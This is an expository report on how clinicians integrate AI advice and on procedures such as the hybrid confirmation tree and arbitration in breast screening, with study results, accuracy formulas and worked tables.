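If people lacked only information about how good the adviser was, a clinic could supply it. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was all they lacked, using 89 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. Each participant gave a direction and a confidence level, saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence level, and then gave a final direction. Some of the seven advisers were more or less accurate than the participant, and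 others differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. For each trial, the researchers calculated the best possible final answer given everything the participant had seen.

Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and the advice generally improved their answers. But they gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each trial. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told them how accurate and well calibrated each side was, and they still made the same errors. The loss was especially large with the best advisers, where the clinicians in the four studies without synergy also lost most.

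A similar result comes from radiology. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet their performance did not improve on average when they saw its output, because they gave it too little weight.

Writing an answer down first may strengthen the attachment to it. The veterinary radiologists who committed before seeing the AI were somewhat less likely to adopt its flags than those who saw them from the start, though the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues was small. (Someone new to the case has no earlier answer to defend, which is an argument for a tie-break by a second person.)

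### Why people sometimes give way to a wrong answer

The endoscopists who gave up 540 right answers weren't foolish. They could not tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, and by their own reading of its output, the AI was right 85% of the time when it gave a diagnosis. Anyone who follows advice that accurate will sometimes make an error by following it. The endoscopists were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, which is the useful measure here. They switched in 77% of disputes when the AI was correct and in 36% when it was wrong.

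Reverberi and colleagues compared ten experienced endoscopists with eleven who had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies, and found that the AI's errors reduced the experts' accuracy more. They attribute this to caution. Missing an adenoma is worse than removing a harmless growth, so the experts were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label from the AI. If so, some of the wrong answers they accepted reflect a sensible weighing of the two kinds of error, which a count of right and wrong answers doesn't measure.

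Other people give way because the AI's output is hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify independently, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong answers. The review also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

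*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of this deference. A commission error, or spoiled answer, is acting on wrong advice despite having contrary information. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Asking the reader to reconsider her disputes with the AI can't catch an omission error, because there is no dispute when neither of them has flagged the case.

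### Showing confidence and giving explanations

The obvious remedy is to tell the reader how confident the AI is, so that she can accept its high-confidence answers and resist its low-confidence ones. Reverberi and colleagues have the best evidence for this. Their device displayed no confidence score, but the endoscopists inferred one from whether its label stayed steady or kept dropping out. They switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disputes when they thought its confidence was very low, and in 89% when they thought it was very high. Their impressions were sound, as the AI was right 67% of the time in the first group and 91% in the second. The endoscopists' own confidence had a weaker effect. They switched in 74% of disputes when it had been low and 60% when it had been very high.

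In the dots experiment, people also saw the adviser's confidence, and they still overweighted their own. Showing a confidence figure is therefore likely to help readers choose among the AI's answers, but they would still tend to discount them. The figure also helps only if it tracks accuracy, and the language models that Shi and colleagues tested were often consistently wrong. A wrong answer shown with high confidence would probably lead more people to abandon a right answer than one shown without a confidence figure.

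Rajpurkar proposes showing the AI's output only when the clinician is unsure. In his team's data, the combination worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. The rule is easy to apply when the clinician commits to a reading first, because the clinic can record her confidence along with her answer. But it would leave every confident human error in place. The endoscopists' first answers were wrong 15% of the time even when they were "very highly" confident, so a screening programme would lose a good part of what the AI could add.

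Explanations have a weaker record. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, explaining it may well help, but a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that visual or written explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Campagner and colleagues share this worry. They would have the AI report how reliable it is on that kind of case, or offer alternative hypotheses for the person to consider, instead of arguing for its own answer.

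### A written reason before a change

Some clinics might require the radiologist to write down why she is changing her answer. The idea is intuitively appealing because a reason such as "the AI marked a cluster of calcium that I had not seen" shows that she looked, whereas "changed to match AI" does not. None of the experiments described here compared revisions with and without a written reason.

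The counts suggest that a rule requiring written reasons should not apply only to changed answers. When the AI disagreed with them, the knee radiologists changed 67 answers and kept 440. Requiring a reason only for changes would have made the 67 mostly beneficial revisions more laborious and done nothing about the 238 errors they kept. Requiring one in every dispute, whether the reader keeps or changes her answer, would at least not favour the first answer. The drawback is the amount of writing. With 920 disputes per 10,000 cases, nearly all of them about healthy people, readers would soon be pasting in stock phrases.

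A less demanding version is to have her mark the part of the image that decided her judgment. If the AI has flagged an area and she still clears the case, she marks that she has examined that area. This directly addresses slips, and most reading software already lets her draw on the image.

### Before and after advice from an AI

Several recent experiments with doctors record an answer before and after the AI's advice, so revisions can be counted, though not all of the experiments count them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. They answered four multiple-choice questions, saw advice from GPT-4 on each and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient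 and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

Some physicians clearly did change their answers. On the first question, only 12% initially chose the recommended answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, and much of the improvement came from that question. But the study reports average scores, which don't show how many right answers the physicians abandoned. It randomized which patient each physician saw but gave all of them the AI's advice, so no group reconsidered without it. The AI's advice was also less stable than the results suggest. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. Because 62% of the physicians had started with that answer, some who reconsidered with that version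 might have had their error confirmed.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* asked emergency physicians to read chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and then showed them an AI's output. In subtle cases, the physicians ordered a CT scan after the alert for about two-thirds of the diagnoses they had initially missed. This correction rate is much higher than in the knee study, perhaps partly because ordering another test is a smaller concession than changing a diagnosis. However, the AI was right about every image in the set, so the study could measure only the correction half of the formula, not how often physicians would spoil a right answer by following the AI.

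### A structured exchange

A conversational AI allows something closer to a discussion between colleagues. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 43 of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's assessment. They then received its diagnoses and next steps, followed by a synthesis that listed where the two assessments agreed and conflicted, with criticisms of each. The physicians could ask more questions, and then had to revise or keep their answers.

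The physicians' average score rose from 75% to 82%. Everett and colleagues also report that the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth up to four points per case, went up in 52 cases, went down in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The increases were also larger on average, totaling 102 points, while the decreases totaled 13. The number of cases with a perfect score on this part rose from 61 to 88. Fourteen of the 43 physicians asked the AI nothing further, but they all still changed something.

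More than four improvements for each decline is a better ratio than in most of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The units differ, though, since a physician can gain a point for a better next step without changing her diagnosis. The physicians still did no better than the AI alone, which scored 87%. Four of the seven clinical studies show the same pattern, in which reconsidering improved the person's answers but did not make them better than the AI's.

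The gain Everett and colleagues found may come from the structured exchange or just from access to a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians used either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and their larger gain is encouraging. But this compares two separate trials, and 32% of the physicians in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to plain access or to the structured exchange would settle the question.

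The exchange takes time. Physicians who answered before consulting the AI spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, including the first answer, compared with 631 for those who consulted it from the start. The difference was statistically significant only after Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds. An extra minute and a half matters much less in a difficult diagnosis than in reading a mammogram, so the method probably suits hospital medicine better than screening.

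The exchange also has a weakness that a one-way display of the AI's answer does not, because the AI changes its answers in response to the physician's. In this trial it tended to repeat the diagnoses that physicians had pasted in, so some of the agreement it listed only repeated what they had written, and a physician who was wrong may have seen her error in the "agree" column. The synthesis was also missing in 10% of the cases where the physician had answered first.

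*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines what happens when the AI is the one that reconsiders. A language model gives a diagnosis, reads a clinician's argument for a different one and then answers again. The researchers record whether it keeps its diagnosis, adopts the clinician's or moves to a third. As the title indicates, the clinician's input can push the model towards a good recommendation or a harmful one. The four outcomes at the start of this section therefore apply to the AI as well as to the person, since it too can correct an error or abandon a right answer.

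A hospital can guard against this by giving one run of the model only the case and storing its answer. A second run then receives both stored answers and lists the agreements and conflicts. If the model's answer changes during the discussion, the physician can see that it changed and that her own argument was the only new input.

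## Sending the case to another person to break the tie

A radiologist who has recorded "normal" tends to defend that answer, so a clinic can instead give the disputed mammogram to a colleague who has not read it yet. Berger and colleagues made this into a fixed procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case, and neither receives the other's answer.
2. If the two answers match, that answer is final.
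3. If they conflict, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's answer, and that person's answer is final.

At least one person has therefore chosen every final answer, which matters where the law or the public expects a human decision. The AI's answer stands in a dispute only if the second person independently reaches it. On a yes-or-no question, the second person's answer always breaks the tie. If the question is which of several diseases a patient has, the second person may name a third one, and the procedure then needs another rule. Berger and colleagues think the tree may work as well on such questions, but they tested it only on yes-or-no questions.

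### Accuracy and cost when errors are independent

Suppose people are right on 80% of cases and the AI on 85%, and their errors are independent. The tree below shows how 1,000 cases would divide.

| First person | AI | Cases | Read by a second person | Final answer right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | Right | 680 | 0 | 680 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 120 | 96 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | 170 | 136 |
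| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 290 | 912 |

The tree is right on 91.2% of cases and takes 1.29 human readings per case. If *p* is the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the AI, the general formulas are:

accuracy = *pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*m*

readings per case = 2 − [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)]

The bracket in the second formula is the chance that the first person and the AI agree.

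The closest human-only procedure is a majority of three, in which a third person reads the case only if the first two disagree. Its accuracy is *p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*), and it takes an average of 3 − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] readings per case. If each person is 80% accurate (*p* = 0.8), the procedure is 89.6% accurate and takes 2.32 readings. The tree is slightly more accurate and takes 44% fewer readings.

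The tree's accuracy simplifies to *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*. The first term is the chance that both people would be right, in which case the AI's answer makes no difference. The second is the chance that they would split and the AI, whose answer then decides the case, is right. The majority of three has the same formula with *p* in place of *m*, so the tree beats it exactly when the AI is more accurate than a person. The tree also beats one person working alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

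There is an upper limit too. The AI alone is right with probability *m*, and *m* is larger than *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m* when

*m* > *p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

If people are 80% accurate, the limit is 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. If the AI is 95% accurate, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the tree makes 56. The limit is the chance that two people who agree with each other are right, because the tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people contradict it. For people who are 70% accurate, the limit is about 84%, and for those who are 90% accurate, it is nearly 99%.

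### When people and the AI make the same errors

To allow for shared errors, Berger and colleagues measure the overlap between two judges with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies and 1 if they always agree. In their model, the second judge copies the first with some probability and otherwise judges independently. If the two judges are equally accurate, the probability of copying equals κ.

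If two people are each 80% accurate and have a κ of 0.4, the second is right 88% of the time when the first is right (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), but only 48% of the time when the first is wrong (0.6 × 0.8). So if the first person makes an error that the AI catches, the tie-breaker will back the error slightly more often than not. With these numbers, the model gives the following accuracies for an AI that is right on 85% of cases.

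| κ between people | κ between people and AI | Majority of three people | Tree | AI alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 83.5% | 86.7% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 83.5% | 85.7% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 83.5% | 84.6% | 85% |

When people tend to make the same errors, the accuracy of a majority of three people falls more than that of the tree, which uses the AI in place of one person. But shared errors also make agreement between two people less reliable, so the AI alone overtakes the tree at about 87% accuracy instead of 94%, even if its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the AI shares some of their errors, that threshold is lower still.

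### Six datasets

Berger and colleagues then tested the tree on six published datasets in which people and a machine had judged the same cases. The machines ranged from a regression on a defendant's age and number of earlier crimes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a majority of three (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
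| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, statistical model | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, language model | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree took between 28% and 44% fewer human readings than the majority of three. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people in all six datasets. Berger and colleagues had chosen the machine's threshold to make the tree as accurate as possible, which could have inflated its accuracy, but the differences held when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

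However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. The overlap between people was larger than the overlap between people and the machine in five of the six. Given the measured overlaps, the model predicts the observed order of accuracy, with the machine first, then the tree, then the majority of three. An organisation free to let the machine decide would have made fewer errors by doing so. The tree is therefore mainly useful to an organisation that needs a person behind each decision.

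The same group's earlier results were more favourable. In *Confirmation trees* (2023), the tree diagnosed skin lesions better than experts or the algorithm alone, which the 2026 analysis contradicts. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found that the tree could beat both the algorithm and a human-only tree when the people were high performers, because skilled experts disagreed with the algorithm on the right cases. This is consistent with the 2026 results, which average over people of all abilities.

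A clinic may want more from the tree than accuracy. If the AI's threshold is so low that it flags everything, the tree flags a case whenever either person would, like a polyarchy of two people. If the threshold is so high that the AI flags nothing, both people have to flag the case, like a hierarchy. Thresholds in between give intermediate trade-offs between true positives and false alarms. In every dataset, at least one threshold let the tree catch more true positives than the majority of three while raising fewer false alarms.

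### A tie-breaker or an adviser

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data. The difference comes from how the two procedures settle disputes.

| Type of dispute | Share of all cases | Tie-breaker right | Advised person right |
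|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

Compared with advice, the tie-breakers correctly settle about eight more disputes per 100 cases when the AI was right, and about four fewer when the AI was wrong. At these rates, the tree does better than advice if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disputes.

Tie-breakers were only a little better than advised people at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Berger and colleagues separate this ability from the general tendency to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, using signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Their measure of the ability, *d′*, is *z*(share of correct answers accepted) − *z*(share of incorrect answers accepted), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In disputes, advised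 people accepted 34% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, a *d′* of about 0.43. Tie-breakers, who did not see the AI's answers, matched 71% of the correct ones and 53% of the incorrect ones, a *d′* of about 0.48. They sided with the AI far more often, and the AI was usually right.

The tie-breakers and the AI were each right in about 21 of every 34 disputes, so asking a second person was on average no more accurate than always siding with the AI. Results varied between datasets, and in some the tree beat the AI alone.

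The 47% also shows a weakness in the model of shared errors, which links the AI to the tie-breaker only through the first person. If the first person is right, the model therefore predicts that the tie-breaker will be right at least as often as usual, even when the AI is wrong. In the ten datasets, people were right on about two-thirds of all cases but on fewer than half of these cases. Some cases are probably hard for everyone, and the AI's errors are concentrated among them.

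### When advice does better

The accuracy of an advised person, with independent errors, is

*pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*mh*

where *h* is the share of correct contrary advice the person accepts and *f* the share of incorrect contrary advice. This is the tree's formula with (1 − *f*) and *h* where the tie-breaker's accuracy would be. Advice therefore wins when the person judges the AI's answers in disputes better than a newcomer would judge the case itself. With people at 80% and the AI at 85%, someone who rejects 80% of wrong advice has to accept 80% of correct advice to match the tree's 91.2%. Accepting only 34% of it gives 83.4%.

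If people can barely do the task, that standard is low. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was close to guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction along with its accuracy did about six points better than the tree. This was one of 16 sets of conditions in which people saw explanations of the AI's answers or other supporting information. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two, and less accurate in three, all involving the hotel reviews. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the tree was about three points more accurate.

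Advice also needs only one person, while the tree needed a second in 20% of cases for experienced endoscopists and in 49% for the hotel reviews. A stricter comparison would give the advised person the same amount of extra help, such as a colleague's opinion on a fifth of the cases, but Berger and colleagues did not test that.

Nobody in either paper was asked to break a tie. Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given alone, paired them in every possible combination, and used the second person's answer whenever the first person's conflicted with the AI's. This keeps the answers fully independent, but those people were reading an ordinary mix of cases. A real tie-breaker would know that every case was disputed and might read more carefully or flag more readily. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the rates at which people accepted advice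 were estimated by comparing groups, not by counting changed answers. The endoscopists answered both with and without advice. They followed correct advice much more often than 34% of the time, and for them the tree's advantage was only one to two points.

### Who should break the tie

The order in which a given pair of people read doesn't affect accuracy, because the final answer is always the majority of three votes. It changes only how many cases each person reads. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) make this point about photographs of the retina in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*. This favours putting the more expensive person second, since the second person reads fewer cases.

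Suppose a junior reader is 75% accurate, a senior reader 90% and the AI 85%, with independent errors. If one reader judges every case and the other breaks ties with the AI, the final answer is right in 93% of cases, whichever reader goes first. In every 1,000 cases, the junior disagrees with the AI on 325 and the senior disagrees with it on 220. Having the senior read first therefore takes fewer readings in total (1,220 against 1,325), but the senior reads 1,000 cases instead of 325.

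Accuracy depends on who breaks the tie. In five of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With a top-third tie-breaker, people in the lowest third did 17 points better than with AI advice, and those in the top third did 5.6 points better. With a bottom-third tie-breaker, all three groups did one to three points worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues ranked people using the same unaided answers they fed into the tree, which probably exaggerates how much a strong tie-breaker helps. But a hospital that gives tie-breaks to whoever is free could easily do worse than if it had just shown the first person the AI's answer.

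Studies of human second opinions also suggest that experience helps. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used 115 pathologists' readings of 240 breast biopsies to simulate ways of getting independent second opinions. According to a summary by Cutler and Kolter, second opinions reduced misclassification from 24.7% to 18%, and pathologists who read more than nine cases a week made fewer errors. Second opinions helped regardless of how confident the pathologists were, which is a reason not to let the first person decide whether a case needs one.

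Even readers with similar years of experience can have different cut-offs. Baek and colleagues rebuilt the tree from stored readings of 6,904 retinal photographs by three specialists with 7 to 11 years of experience. For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, one specialist flagged 7.8% of the images and another 17.4%. The tree's sensitivity ranged from 84.2% to 95.0%, depending on which two specialists took part. A majority vote of the three specialists had a sensitivity of 84.5%. For diabetic eye disease and blocked retinal veins, the specialists agreed closely, so the choice of specialists made little difference.

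The tree needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per image in that study, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for two people and an arbitrator. The reduction came almost entirely from dropping one of the two compulsory readings. For blocked veins, the AI and the first person disagreed on 7.3% of images, while two specialists disagreed on only 0.2% or 0.3%, yet the tree still needed about half as many readings.

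The tie-breakers were much better at correcting the AI's false alarms than its misses. For macular degeneration, the tree corrected 64% to 94% of the false alarms, depending on the specialists, but only 3% to 30% of the misses. Correcting a miss requires both people to flag an eye that the AI cleared, and the eyes that the AI misses may well be the ones with faint signs.

These results call for some caution. The reference answers came largely from the same three specialists, because the study treated any answer all three agreed on as correct. This favours the human-only procedure, which had 100% specificity for two of the diseases. Baek and colleagues also excluded images that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify, which are the kind that cause disputes. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI.

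### What the tie-breaker should see

The tree requires the second person to answer without seeing the AI's answer, and in the reconstructed data that person did not see the first person's either. If the second person could see one of these answers and always followed it, that answer would win every disagreement. At the screening centres that Warren and colleagues studied, arbitrators can see both readers' opinions and their drawings of the suspicious areas, so those programmes use a different procedure from the tree.

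The experiment by Sossavi and colleagues gives some idea of how earlier marks affect the next reader. The second readers saw boxes that a radiologist or the AI had drawn on the mammograms and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. Counting each breast separately, second readers wrongly flagged a healthy breast in 201 of 394 readings (51%) when the first reader had also flagged it, and in 55 of 998 (5.5%) when the first reader had cleared it. Some of that gap must exist because certain healthy breasts look suspicious to everyone. The study had no group of second readers who saw no marks, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the marks' influence. It also sent every case to a second reader, not just disputed ones.

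If the marks are hidden, the tie-breaker may miss a tiny spot the AI found, for the same reason the first person did. A blind tie-breaker might also flag the case because of a different spot, and the vote would then count as agreement with the AI even though they had flagged different things. A clinic could have the tie-breaker record an answer first, then see the earlier marks and revise it if necessary. This keeps the independent vote on file and lets the tie-breaker correct a mistake, although none of these studies tested it.

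A tie-breaker who reads only disputed cases knows that one side flagged each case and the other cleared it, even if she sees no earlier answers. Mixing in some agreed cases would conceal that. It would require extra readings, but the clinic needs to audit a random sample of agreed cases anyway, and an audit of 300 could supply the cases to mix in.

### Breaking ties in the 10,000 cases

In the invented set, the first person and the AI disagree on 920 people, 20 of whom are diseased. Suppose the tie-breaker flags 15 of the 20 and clears 720 of the 900 healthy people. With the 70 diseased and 95 healthy people whom both sides flagged, the clinic flags 85 diseased people and 275 healthy ones.

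| Procedure | Diseased people flagged | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Believe-the-positive | 90 | 995 |
| Tie-break | 85 | 275 |
| First person reconsiders | 82 | 441 |
| Human alone | 80 | 495 |
| Believe-the-negative | 70 | 95 |

The tie-break does better than the human alone on both measures, and it requires 920 extra readings, or about 9%. It also does better than the hypothetical reader who reconsidered her own answers. Compared with the fixed rules, it does the least harm if a missed case is as bad as 12 to 144 false alarms. Believe-the-negative is better below that range, and believe-the-positive is better above it.

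The tie-breaker in this example does worse on disputed cases than the first person does on all cases, because disputed cases tend to be harder. If her sensitivity on disputed cases were 80% and her specificity 95%, the same as the first person's on all cases, the clinic would flag 86 diseased people and 140 healthy ones. If she tossed a coin, it would flag 80 diseased people and 545 healthy ones, which is worse than using no AI.

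A tie-breaker who gets used to clearing people is a bigger risk. Suppose she clears 880 of the 900 healthy people but flags only five of the 20 diseased people. The clinic then flags 75 diseased people and 115 healthy ones, so it finds five fewer patients than the first person would have found alone. She is still right in 96% of disputes, compared with 80% for the tie-breaker who flagged 15 of the diseased people. To notice the difference, the clinic has to count the diseased people each tie-breaker clears, and with only 20 among 920 disputes, a reliable count would take several years of follow-up.

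## Arbitration and consensus meetings in breast screening

Arbitrators in breast screening usually know what the earlier readers thought, unlike the second person in the hybrid confirmation tree. In the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, arbitrators also look at the woman's previous mammogram if she has one.

### Who decides, and which cases

In Australia, a single highly experienced third reader settles disputes, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. The London centres use pairs. *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, from the trade news site AuntMinnie, reports that in Dublin three to five radiologists meet biweekly, and some may already have read the disputed mammograms. AuntMinnie also reports that, of 33 English centres, 11 used a third reader and 22 a consensus process.

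Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, examined 26 studies and found that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. Some procedures combine the two. In Norway, the two original readers first discuss the case, and someone else decides only if they can't agree.

A programme also has to choose between arbitrating only the disputes and arbitrating every proposed recall. Reviewing joint recalls can remove false alarms that arbitrating only disputes would miss, such as those for the 95 healthy people in the invented set whom both the human and the AI flag. Hackney and colleagues cite two programmes that reviewed joint recalls and overturned 17.9% and 10.7% of those on which both readers had agreed. At the higher rate, the clinic in the invented set would clear about 30 of the 165 people flagged by both the human and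 the AI, though some of those 30 might have the disease.

The number of disputes depends on how suspicious a reader must be to flag a screen. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 to 5, and a 2, meaning "probably benign", is enough to start a discussion. They disagreed on 5.3% of about a million screens, compared with 1.3% in Dublin. Disputed cases made up 23.0% of the cancers that Norwegian screening detected, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. The figure was 9.4% in Dublin. At King's College Hospital in London it was 8.5%, and 85% of the disputed abnormalities measured 15 mm or less, according to Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*. A programme that discusses faint suspicions therefore relies more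 on its meetings to identify cancers correctly.

Arbitration removes many recalls. In the 33 English centres, the first reader recalled 4.76% of 805,206 women and at least one of the two readers recalled 6.19%, but 4.08% were recalled after arbitration, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Two readers with arbitration recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have.

### What arbitration loses when both readers are human

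Some of the women whom arbitrators clear have cancer, and a programme usually learns of this only when the tumour appears later. A Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed, which helped show which of them had cancer. Klompenhouwer and colleagues then asked a third radiologist, who didn't know the outcomes, to decide the same disputes. In Hackney and colleagues' summary of the results for 84,927 mammograms, arbitration would have lowered the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0% when the second reader hadn't seen the first reader's opinion.

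Cancers detected would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 per 1,000 screens, and arbitration would have avoided about 16 false alarms for each cancer it lost. If a missed cancer is considered worse than 16 false alarms, it would have been better to recall every woman whose readers disagreed. Klompenhouwer and colleagues also tried arbitrating only the recalls that readers had coded as inconclusive. This cut the recall rate to 2.8%, and sensitivity fell to 81.2%, a drop that could easily be chance.

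Some researchers tested software as the arbitrator well before modern AI. James and Cornford ran older detection software on 240 disputes from 2003 and 2004, which included 18 cancers at the disputed spot. The software would have recalled 16 of the 18, compared with 15 for the human arbitrator, but it would also have recalled about 50 more healthy women.

### Replacing the second reader with an AI

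The largest test of arbitration between a person and an AI is the London study. Warren and colleagues took the records of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each centre. They excluded 4,354 whose images the AI could not process, such as women with implants, and 44 whose clinical information was insufficient or contradictory. They then simulated two versions of screening for each of the remaining 45,602 women. The human arm used the recorded decisions of her two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the decision of Google's AI. The researchers selected cases for arbitration by each centre's usual rule, for a total of 8,732 across the two arms.

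Twenty-two readers (18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers) arbitrated these cases in pairs. Each pair looked at the current and previous mammograms, then received the first reader's notes with either the second reader's notes or the AI's boxes, and agreed on a decision. New pairs arbitrated both arms, so a difference between the arms can't come from comparing new arbitrators with those from the women's original care.

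After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The AI arm passed its test of non-inferiority, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Warren and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points. This is very generous for specificity, since it would allow about 2,240 extra false recalls among the 44,879 healthy women, when the human arm made only about 1,570. Warren and colleagues concede that they could have used a smaller margin. The results were well within it, though. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse with AI to 3.2 points better, or from five fewer cancers detected to 23 more.

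Sensitivity is near 50% because the 723 cancers counted include those found during 39 months of follow-up, and the original screening had found only 352 of them. Reproducing the programme's original decisions exactly would therefore give a sensitivity of 48.7%. Some of the other 371 tumours were probably too small to see at the time, or did not yet exist, so no reader could come close to 100%. The long follow-up can show whether the AI detects cancers earlier than people do.

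The AI flagged many of those later cancers, but the arbitrators cleared most of them. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of women. "Before arbitration" means that at least one of the two readers flagged the case.

| Group of women | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer found at screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
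| Cancer found between rounds (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Healthy (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still flagged. Replacing the second reader with the AI initially flagged 70 more cancers, but the difference fell to nine after arbitration. Arbitration also brought the number of false alarms in the AI arm slightly below that in the human arm. So the AI saved a good deal of reading time but did not measurably improve the programme's early detection of cancer.

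The average combines two centres with different results. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the AI arm recalled 3.7% of women and the human arm 4.3%, a statistically significant improvement. At the other, which also arbitrates joint recalls, the rates were 4.2% and 4.1%. When joint recalls also go to arbitration, changing the second reader has less influence on the outcome.

### The 93 cancers that arbitrators cleared

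In the AI arm, arbitrators considered 3,124 healthy women whom the AI had flagged and correctly cleared 2,307 (74%). They also cleared 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, while 28 appeared between rounds and 52 were found at the next round.

The obvious reading is that people threw away 93 correct answers. But the AI's answer was often correct only because the woman had a cancer somewhere, not because the AI had found it. Experts had marked the true location for 84 of the 93:

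| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---:|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other spots | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, a recall would have sent the woman for tests on a healthy part of her breast. Those tests might have found the tumour by luck, but the arbitrators were right to reject the area they saw. The same problem affects the AI's results on later cancers generally. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the women whose cancers appeared between rounds, but it marked the right place in only 16%.

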